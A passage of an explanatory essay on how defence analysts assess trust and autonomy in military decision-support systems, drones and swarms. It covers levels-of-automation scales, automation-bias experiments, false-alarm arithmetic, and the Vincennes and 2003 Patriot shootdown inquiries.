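# Trust and autonomy in military decision support: how defence analysts have assessed AI, robots and swarms

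## What military decision aids do, and what autonomy and trust mean

A military decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or proposes information, targets or plans for a person who makes the decision. A simple example is a digital map that updates itself with reported enemy positions. More ambitious systems compare satellite images, mark vehicles that look like missile launchers and suggest which artillery battery could hit each vehicle. Armed forces also have some weapons that find and attack targets without a person choosing each one, and they are buying drones and ground robots that need less and less steering. Since the 1970s, defence analysts have studied how much of a task people should hand over to such machines and how far they should believe the information the machines provide.

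Military decision aids predate the current interest in AI. In the 1980s US forces fielded the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, which used expert systems (programs that apply rules written by specialists) and could engage incoming aircraft and missiles automatically if their operators allowed it (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026). *Beyond Targeting*, the 2026 study that recounts this history for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also describes what a current AI-enabled system does. It takes in and organises many kinds of data, generates information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, shares the picture with others, and feeds existing military systems directly. Because it automates some of those steps, a system called a decision aid also takes some actions itself.

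### One target, from sensor to strike

Suppose a truck-mounted rocket launcher has parked under trees at the edge of a village. A drone passes overhead and records a shape that was not there yesterday. Noticing the new shape is detection, and software can do most of it by comparing the two days' images and filtering out the thousands of frames in which nothing changed. Somebody then has to identify the shape. A launcher and a lorry loaded with pipes look similar from above, and an image classifier (a program trained on labelled pictures) will attach a label and a score to the object. The next step is location, which means finding coordinates exact enough for a weapon to use and updating them if the truck drives off.

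Checking takes, or should take, the longest. Analysts look for a second source, such as an intercepted radio call. They consult lists of protected sites, estimate who else is nearby and pass the file to a military lawyer. They also have to establish that the truck counts as a target. The Pentagon manual that Aftergood (2016) described in *Target Development*, for the Federation of American Scientists, defines a target as something that performs a function for the adversary and that planners are considering for attack or other action. According to the manual, carelessness at this stage can, in extreme cases, have strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies. Software can also help with checking. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, a journal article, gives calculating expected collateral damage as one use.

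The US Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, leaves commanders the final say on targeting and acceptable risk, according to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*. The recommendation a commander reviews may already specify a battery, a munition and a time. Once the commander approves it, the strike begins with a message to the firing unit. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list creating and sending such messages among the steps a decision-support system can automate. The final step is assessment, which involves another drone pass, another comparison of images, and a judgement on whether the launcher was destroyed or has only moved.

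Doctrines divide this sequence differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condensed several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, executing the mission, and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back to earlier ones. Decision-support software could be used in all four, though Blanchard and Bruun judged that its use for setting goals was probably still more aspiration than fact. Its output may be a description (there is a vehicle here), a prediction (it will probably move at dusk) or a recommendation (hit it before then), and one program may produce one or more of these.

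Military writers often summarise this process as the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd described. Each side in a fight observes, orients itself by fitting what it has observed to what it already knows, decides, acts, and starts again. The side that completes the loop faster can act while its opponent is still responding to a situation that no longer exists, which is the usual argument for buying decision-support software. For the launcher, detection is observing, while identification, location and much of the checking are orienting. Most of the time saved by software comes from these steps. The person who decides then becomes the slow part of the loop, which puts them under pressure.

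### How an aid can shape a strike that a person approves

In the launcher example, everything passed through a person before any attack. An autonomous weapon removes that stage, because once a person activates it, it identifies, selects and attacks whatever fits a preset target profile. Blanchard and Bruun explain the difference by how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misclassifies the pipe lorry as a launcher will attack the lorry unless something stops the attack, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes no harm until a person accepts the label and acts on it.

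Officials rely heavily on that difference. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," in a post that also praised AI tools for turning hours of work into seconds. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute this reassurance. They reject the common view that such systems augment human decisions without influencing them.

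A hypothetical example shows why the objection has force. Suppose a region holds 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers, and a classifier finds 90 per cent of the launchers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles. It produces 18 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged vehicles are launchers. A reviewer who approves every alert would mostly be approving attacks on other vehicles. Four analysts working for an hour would have about two minutes for each alert. If the software ranks the alerts and the analysts only get through the top 30, the ranking determines which vehicles they review. However careful they are, they cannot catch the two launchers the classifier missed, because those never appear as alerts.

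Another risk is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a person in this position can become a "passive approver". They also point out that the problem may come from a design choice, even without a technical fault or user error. The ranking rule and the number of items on the screen are both design choices.

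A fair reply is that without the software, the same four analysts would face 10,000 unsorted vehicles. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts in its 2025 submission to the United Nations that well-designed aids, properly used, may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm, provided they support human decisions and neither hinder nor replace them. It adds that the law of war binds the people using the system. A commander therefore cannot pass the legal duty to the classifier, however much of the actual judgement is left to it.

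Changing a system's mode can also change whether it counts as a decision aid or a weapon. In manual mode, a Patriot battery detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to fire, while in "auto-fire" mode the battery fires by itself, using the same missiles and radar. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category may depend more on its configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements than on anything built into it.

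US policy on this boundary is also shifting. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, reports, citing Bloomberg, that the Pentagon approved an unpublished targeting doctrine in April 2026. A person initiates each action under the existing procedure, but under the new one AI would start some steps while a person supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. That can be true under the new doctrine, because a program can open a target file, fill it in and send it up for approval without firing anything.

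Such software may itself count as an autonomous weapon under US policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms with people aboard. It defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do without an operator. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, applies that definition literally and concludes that software is the autonomous weapon if it fuses the sensor feeds, picks the targets and commands the drones with no further human intervention. That seems right. But the paper also includes any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would cover a classifier that merely flagged a truck. This second proposal is much broader, and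 the argument for the first does not support it. The question matters now because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a long study for the research organisation CNA, distinguishes automation from autonomy, terms that people often use interchangeably. An automated system carries out tasks by rules fixed in advance, typically in surroundings that do not change much. An autonomous system can put together and choose among courses of action (complete options for carrying out a mission) for itself, including in situations nobody programmed it for. A missile that flies a stored route is automated. A drone would be autonomous if it found a new air-defence battery across its path, worked out another route and chose which of two objectives it could still reach.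 The British Ministry of Defence has similarly defined an autonomous system as "capable of understanding high-level intent and direction" (quoted in Krause, 2021, *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*).

A second usage concerns the person's role. With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, as the Patriot does in manual mode. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system, works this way when its crew has switched on automatic engagement. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the machine or can step in. Ilachinski knew of only one possible case in service, the Israeli Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air until it detects a radar and then attacks it. The phrases have spread beyond engineering to policy and law. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End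 of the Loop*, notes that White House policy forbids agencies from using AI to remove the "human in the loop" from steps critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. DiNapoli also cites a legal scholar's description of a weapon that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, as its operator prefers.

These two usages classify some systems differently, which weakens much of the later argument. Harpy attacks without supervision but follows a fixed rule (find this kind of emitter and hit it), so it is merely automated by Ilachinski's first definition. Some people class landmines as autonomous weapons, although a landmine chooses nothing. Conversely, a planning program that composes options its makers never thought of is autonomous in the first sense, even with a human in the loop. Even careful writers switch between the two usages. Bondar and Mande state that nobody has fielded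 true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons either, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon's own terms distinguish. Krause prefers to treat autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on at least three things: the command relationship between operator and machine, the kinds of decision the operator delegates, and how mature and reliable the machine is. On this view, a Patriot crew that switches to auto-fire changes the command relationship and the decisions it delegates without making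 the machine any more mature or reliable, which helps show the danger. Other writers have tried to express the degree of autonomy as a single number, on scales that run from the human doing everything to the machine doing everything.

A swarm is a group of many robots whose joint behaviour arises largely from local rules and communication among them. Each robot adjusts to its neighbours, and one person directs the whole group. Many drones flying at once are not necessarily a swarm. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind each small attack drone in Ukraine, so flying a hundred of them at once takes a hundred crews. According to Ilachinski, swarms are attractive because the robots can split a task and work in parallel, act in several places at once, and carry on after losing a few of their number. The drawback is emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole swarm that nobody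 can readily predict from the rules of its parts.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In this field, trust is a person's attitude that a machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Trustworthiness is how far the machine deserves that trust, given how well it performs in the conditions at hand. Reliance is what the person does with the machine's output, whether they accept, check or reject it. In ordinary speech, "trust" can mean any of the three, but the launcher example shows why they need separate terms.

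An officer who saw the classifier perform superbly in a desert exercise still trusts it in forest, where it does badly and is no longer trustworthy. A colleague distrusts the current version, which is excellent, and ignores it because he remembers one embarrassing false alarm from an early version. A third officer thinks the classifier is poor but relies on it anyway, because she has two minutes per alert and no other source. A fourth trusts it but still checks every alert because the rules require a second source.

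Analysts want calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the machine can do. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) explain in *Trusted Partners*, another CSET study, that people with too little trust leave good systems unused and lose time, while people with too much rely on systems that are limited or untested. They cite the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as a civilian example of how closely trustworthiness depends on conditions. Its automated driving system recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulation, but it performed much worse with people who behaved unexpectedly, for example by jaywalking or walking beside a bicycle.

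The distinction between trust and reliance also matters for measurement. Researchers ask people to rate their trust in surveys, record brain activity and facial expressions, or watch whether people follow the machine's advice. With the last method, researchers record reliance and infer trust from it, so they would count an officer as trusting the machine even if the officer followed its advice only because there were two minutes to handle each alert.

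### Who the analysts are and how they work

Most people who produce these assessments work in four kinds of institution. Advisory boards, above all the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, bring together outside scientists and executives to study a question and recommend policy. Federally funded research centres are private organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They include the Center for Naval Analyses, which is part of CNA, and others run by RAND. The armed services have their own laboratories, such as the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and Britain has its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Think tanks and university centres, such as SIPRI, CSIS and CSET, are freer to publish but often have less access. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco admit that classification limits what they know about systems now in use.

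None of these bodies is impartial. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the SIPRI study. Ilachinski's central thesis is that the rise of military robotics offers an enormous opportunity for military operations research. CNA sells that research, which gives it a stake in his thesis but does not make him wrong.

Defence analysts' oldest method is operational analysis, which uses data and arithmetic to compare ways of doing a military task. RAND researchers, for instance, estimated that a supply convoy with soldiers in the lead truck and unmanned trucks behind it would put 37 per cent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. The estimate does not show whether the soldiers would trust the unmanned trucks. Konaev and colleagues found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI study trust directly. Most try to build trust into the machine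 through features such as explanations of its output.

Wargames put officers into an invented conflict and record what they choose, so they are useful for studying how people might use a machine that does not exist yet. Simulation replaces some or all of the players with software. Ilachinski recommends models in which many simple agents interact, because analysts can use them to see how a small change in the rules alters a whole swarm. In trials, real operators use real equipment. Ilachinski objects that the usual military test is closed and scripted, while an autonomous system has too many possible states to test them all, and one that learns would need to be tested repeatedly.

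After a strike goes wrong, accident investigators use recordings and testimony to reconstruct what the machine displayed and how the crew responded. The stakes in these cases are more real than in any wargame or trial. But each inquiry covers a single failure, and there is hardly any record of the many days when the same crew rightly relied on the same machine.

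## Scales of automation and the first theories of trust, 1978 to 2004

The best-known scale of machine autonomy comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The report reviewed what engineers then knew about teleoperators, which are vehicles or mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank did the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with US Navy funding. A Naval Ocean Systems Center report on a related robot arm lists the Office of Naval Research as the sponsor.

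Divers were working close to the depths their bodies could stand, and death rates among commercial divers in the North Sea were alarming. Crewed submersibles needed an expensive pressure hull. Remote arms were safer but slow and clumsy, and their control signals were delayed and noisy. Nobody knew how to build a robot that could do the whole job alone. Sheridan proposed supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer a short task, watches it work and steps in if something goes wrong. In the MIT laboratory, an operator could teach an arm to remove a nut. The arm gave the nut half a turn, pulled on it and measured the resistance. If it met resistance, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm turned it again. Once the arm had been taught the routine, the operator could run all of it by pressing one button.

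An arm like that is neither manual nor fully automatic. Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the scale was a reply to the popular idea that a system is either automated or it isn't, and that the 1978 report never intended it as guidance for designers. The original table ran to three pages. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, condensed it to ten lines, which amount to this:

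| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
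| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

At level 5 a human is in the loop, and at level 6 a human is on the loop. From level 7 upwards the human cannot stop the action, and the levels differ only in what the human learns afterwards. A Patriot battery in manual mode is at about level 5. The same auto-fire setting can be at level 6 if the crew has time to stop the launch, or effectively at level 7 if the incoming missile is too fast for that. The definition of level 6 changed from allowing the human plenty of time to stop the machine in the 1978 wording to allowing a restricted time in the 2000 wording.

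The numbers rank systems but do not measure the distances between them. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options the computer offers, levels 5 and 6 who authorises the action, and the rest mostly reporting, so it makes no sense to call level 8 twice as autonomous as level 4. A worse problem for targeting is that the scale starts from a set of options, so it does not cover the software that decided which images an analyst would see.

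### Separate levels for separate functions

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) divides a task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Its ten levels of automation are different ways of sharing these functions between person and computer. In "batch processing", the person thinks of the options and picks one, and the computer carries it out. In a "rigid system", the computer draws up the list and the person has to choose from it. Both leave the choice to a human, but an officer using the rigid system cannot pick a course of action that the software did not list.

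Endsley and Kaber tested the scheme on thirty people doing a simulated control task in which the automation sometimes failed. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the computer did the implementing. After a failure, people recovered worse if the automation had been doing the implementing for them. Performance was also worse when person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. This last result suggests that adding a machine's ideas to a planning staff's own may not always help, though a laboratory control task is very different from staff planning.

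The 2000 model went further and dropped the single ladder. Parasuraman and colleagues also had four functions, which they called information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each gets its own level, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. Suppose a target-recommendation tool is looking for the truck-mounted rocket launcher parked under trees. Its profile might look like this:

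| Function | What the tool does | Automation | What a person can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Steers the drone's camera and discards images in which nothing has changed | High | Only the images it keeps |
| Analysing it | Labels the shape a launcher, gives a score, matches it to a radio intercept | High | The label against the picture, given time |
| Choosing | Proposes one battery, one munition and a time | Medium (level 5) | Whether to approve, reject or ask for another plan |
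| Acting | Sends the approved order; a crew loads and fires | Low to medium | The crew can query the order |

An official who described only the third row would say, correctly, that a human decides. That statement would still be true if a software update made the tool discard twice as many images, but the commander would be deciding with fewer images. For anyone assessing a decision-support system, the main advantage of the 2000 model is that it distinguishes between these two versions of the tool, which the original scale would give the same number.

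Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each level first by its effect on the people using the system, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. They stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A later flight simulation, reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), shows one such change. Twelve professional pilots had to keep their aircraft on track while finding, identifying and attacking targets. They tracked more accurately when a computer located and identified each target and left them the weapon release than when they did the targeting by hand. Partial automation therefore freed some of their attention for flying. Tracking accuracy does not measure how carefully they judged the computer's targets.

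It is doubtful that any of these models predicts behaviour well outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning later agreed with Kaber himself that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ from what happens in real life. The Defense Science Board went further in 2012 and advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. The four-function model still seems useful for describing who does what, though. The target tool's profile is informative even if it can't be used to predict how often a tired officer will approve a bad recommendation.

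### Misuse, disuse and the arithmetic of false alarms

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it when it would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

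The term "abuse" shifts some of the blame away from the operator. For example, a manager who installs a targeting tool and then cuts the number of analysts makes misuse hard to avoid. Army researchers soon adopted part of this vocabulary. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, began from the finding that people often underuse automated aids and often rely on them too heavily.

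False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and they often arise because designers ignore the base rate, meaning how common the thing they want to detect actually is. The launcher classifier had this problem with vehicles. Now take an air-defence aid that watches 1,000 aircraft tracks, of which 10 are hostile. It flags 90 per cent of the hostile tracks and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. That gives 9 true alarms, and 5 per cent of 990 gives 49 or 50 false ones. Only about 9 of the 58 alarms are real. In the notation of probability theory:

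P(hostile given an alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

An operator who accepts every alarm will catch nine of the ten hostile aircraft but will also treat about 49 harmless ones as hostile. Those errors waste a lot of fuel if accepting an alarm means sending a fighter to look, and they are catastrophic if it means firing. An operator who has learned from experience to reject every alarm will be right about 85 per cent of the time but will let all ten hostile aircraft through.

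The aid's maker could truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate, since it classifies about 950 of the 1,000 tracks correctly, but an aid that never sounded would be 99 per cent accurate. When the alarm sounds, the chance that a given track is hostile rises from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. That is a good reason to examine the track more closely, but the probability is still far too low to justify shooting at it.

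Designers can reduce the false alarms by making the aid less sensitive. Suppose a stricter setting flags 70 per cent of hostile tracks and only 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. The aid would then give 7 true alarms and about 5 false ones, so more than half would be real, but it would miss three hostile aircraft instead of one. Which setting is better depends on what one hostile aircraft could do and what happens after an alarm, and the engineers who choose the threshold may not know either of these things.

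### An early experiment on automation bias

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether people would follow an automated aid when better evidence was in front of them. They compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without the aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol lined up with a moving target. They also watched a map and four gauges, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 of these events over eight flights of about eight minutes each.

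Half the students had the aid, which displayed a message when an event occurred and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and other instruments were always right. The aid displayed no message at six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41 per cent) of the six events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent) of the same events. These misses are errors of omission. Aided students made even more errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong instruction. They averaged 3.92 out of a possible six, about 65 per cent, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

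Skitka's report to NASA shows that the students with the aid did better overall, although the published abstract states that the unaided group outperformed the aided one. Across all 100 events, the aided students responded correctly to 88.67 on average and the unaided students to 83.68. The aid improved students' responses on the 88 events it got right and made them much worse on the other 12. If people's behaviour stayed the same, the aid could have failed on nearly one event in five before its users did worse overall than people with no aid. But this calculation counts every mistake equally. In air defence, a single commission error may lead to an airliner being shot down, and reading other gauges correctly would not make up for that.

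The aided students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. They still relied on it too much, which is a good reason to be careful with studies that measure trust only by asking people. The students who made more errors of both kinds tended to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility.

These were undergraduates earning course credit, who faced no consequences for mistakes. But professionals did not obviously do better. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a display showed a false engine fire message. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose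 a fire.

Skitka's second experiment tested some obvious remedies on 144 more students. Half the crews had two people, both responsible for monitoring, and some crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. Neither measure significantly reduced errors of either kind. Only the training crews received beforehand affected commission errors. These results are discouraging because armies tend to use a second reviewer and a warning label, although a student co-pilot doing multiplication problems is a weak substitute for a military lawyer.

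The students' aid, unlike the air-defence aid, gave only 6 wrong instructions out of 94, so following it was usually a good habit. When about 85 per cent of alarms are false, operators will probably learn to ignore them. Because rare errors encourage misuse and constant false alarms encourage disuse, the same crew could make both mistakes with two machines on the same console.

### Lee and See's account of calibrated trust

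By the early 2000s there were many studies of trust in automation, and their findings seemed to conflict. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argued that some of the confusion came from using the word "trust" for several things. They borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance, so an operator may trust an aid and still be too busy to switch it on.

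Lee and See's idea of calibration connects to the 1997 terms, since too much trust can lead to misuse and too little to disuse. They added two other requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better automation from worse. Someone who trusts an aid that is right half the time about as much as one that is nearly always right has poor resolution. Specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function of the machine at a particular moment.

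The air-defence aid shows why specificity matters. On a quiet day its alarms are right 15 per cent of the time, but the tracks it leaves unflagged are harmless about 99.9 per cent of the time, since only one of roughly 940 is hostile. An operator with one overall level of trust in the aid will misjudge either its alarms or its unflagged tracks. Then an attack begins, and 200 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile. With the same settings, the aid now produces 180 true alarms and 40 false ones, so 82 per cent of its alarms are real. The absence of an alarm has become less reliable, because 20 of the 780 unflagged tracks are hostile. To stay calibrated, the operator would have to start trusting the alarms more and the absence of an alarm less, probably within minutes, and the aid's record on quiet days would not help.

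Lee and See describe three bases of trust in automation: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are now using it for that. Suppose an air-defence aid did very well in trials. An operator who knows only this can judge the aid only by its performance. A second operator knows that the aid treats any aircraft without a transponder reply as suspicious, so she expects it to wrongly flag light aircraft with broken transponders. A third knows that the aid was designed for the open ocean, and that the ship is now under a civilian air route. Only the second and third operators have reason to lower their trust before the aid makes its first mistake.

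Lee and See also argue that trust tends to be more fragile when it rests on a single basis than when it rests on several. This is a practical reason to tell operators how a system works and what it was built to do, as well as show them its scores. The advice is harder to follow when the system is a neural network whose developers cannot fully explain its outputs.

Choosing operators who are more suspicious of automation may not help them detect its failures. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular machine, though they offer this as something to investigate.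 They also cite a finding by Riley that pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. Experience with reliable automation might therefore make a crew more likely to trust a faulty system.

Much of the theory came from research on trust between people in marriages, firms and markets. Lee and See expected an organisation's habits, its gossip and a machine's reputation to affect trust in automation too, but acknowledged that very little research had tested this. These influences could be very strong in a military crew. A sergeant may rely on an aid because the captain trusts it, or ignore it because of a story from another battery, without considering its actual error rate. Experimenters only began to study military pilots and officers in any number in the following decade.

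## Air-defence accidents and what their investigators concluded, 1988 to 2007

The most detailed early evidence of how military crews used automation in combat comes from accident inquiries. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes, which carried the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The inquiries support the usual lesson drawn from such cases, that operators trusted their machines too much, for at most one of the three shootdowns.

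### What Aegis displayed and what the crew believed

The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with Iran's air force. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and US intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July holiday. Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the airliner's seven-minute flight from the ship's data tapes in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

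Aegis detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The sailor in charge of identifying aircraft looked for it in the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. He also used the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio signal and reads the reply from an aircraft's transponder. His indicator showed code 1100 in Mode II, a military reply that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large display in front of the captain.

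The airliner never sent that code. The indicator accepted replies only from a chosen distance, which the sailor had to change by hand. He selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas but didn't change the distance for almost 90 seconds, so the indicator was still picking up signals from the airfield as the airliner flew towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because the atmosphere that day was carrying signals unusually far.

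When the captain fired, the crew's picture differed from the recorded data on almost every important point:

| | Aegis data | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III only, which civilian aircraft use | Mode II, so an F-14 |
| Altitude | About 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Course | Inside the airway, 3.4 nautical miles from its centre | Leaving the airway to attack |

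The public heard the crew's version first. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the plane was diving and outside its usual corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the boats. One of his guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell to the floor. An officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. He had told his superiors he would fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited at that distance because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. About a minute later a petty officer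 began reporting that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. Rogers fired when it was ten miles away.

A small readout on each operator's console showed altitude, which the large display could not. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence had one of these readouts directly in front of him but passed on the petty officer's reports without checking it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Rogers had also made him responsible for the ship's radio reports on both battles, which left him less time to check.

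A Navy medical team suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. Fogarty also allowed for a simpler mistake: the petty officer may have read out the range, which really was falling, and listeners may have taken it for the altitude. The evidence cannot settle which explanation is right, because the tapes did not record what the senior officers called up on their displays, and events after the launch affected some of the testimony. One supervisor, for example, remembered 7,800 feet, which matched the altitude of the airliner as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

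The senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft the same way, and that the altitude report alone was unlikely to have been decisive. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been decisive. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his own system. Crist and Fogarty are more convincing, because Rogers had already held his fire once when one piece of evidence was missing, even though he believed the aircraft was an F-14.

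The captain of the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. His decision was easier, though, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not fighting gunboats.

### How a Tornado became a missile

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery fired on it. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, explains how this happened.

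Patriot's computer classified incoming missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions, were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world. The descending Tornado met these criteria. It did not reply when the battery interrogated it, and the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

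The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started and found nothing wrong. The battery could also have used the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft had, but it did not have the codes loaded. The RAF board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though they may have made no difference to this aircraft, since there was no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any interrogation during the mission.

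The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and included little on spotting false alarms.

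### The order that fired a missile

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an extra check before Patriot fired again. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) reports that units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the computer could fire only after someone had returned a launcher to ready. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of the human side of the shootdowns.

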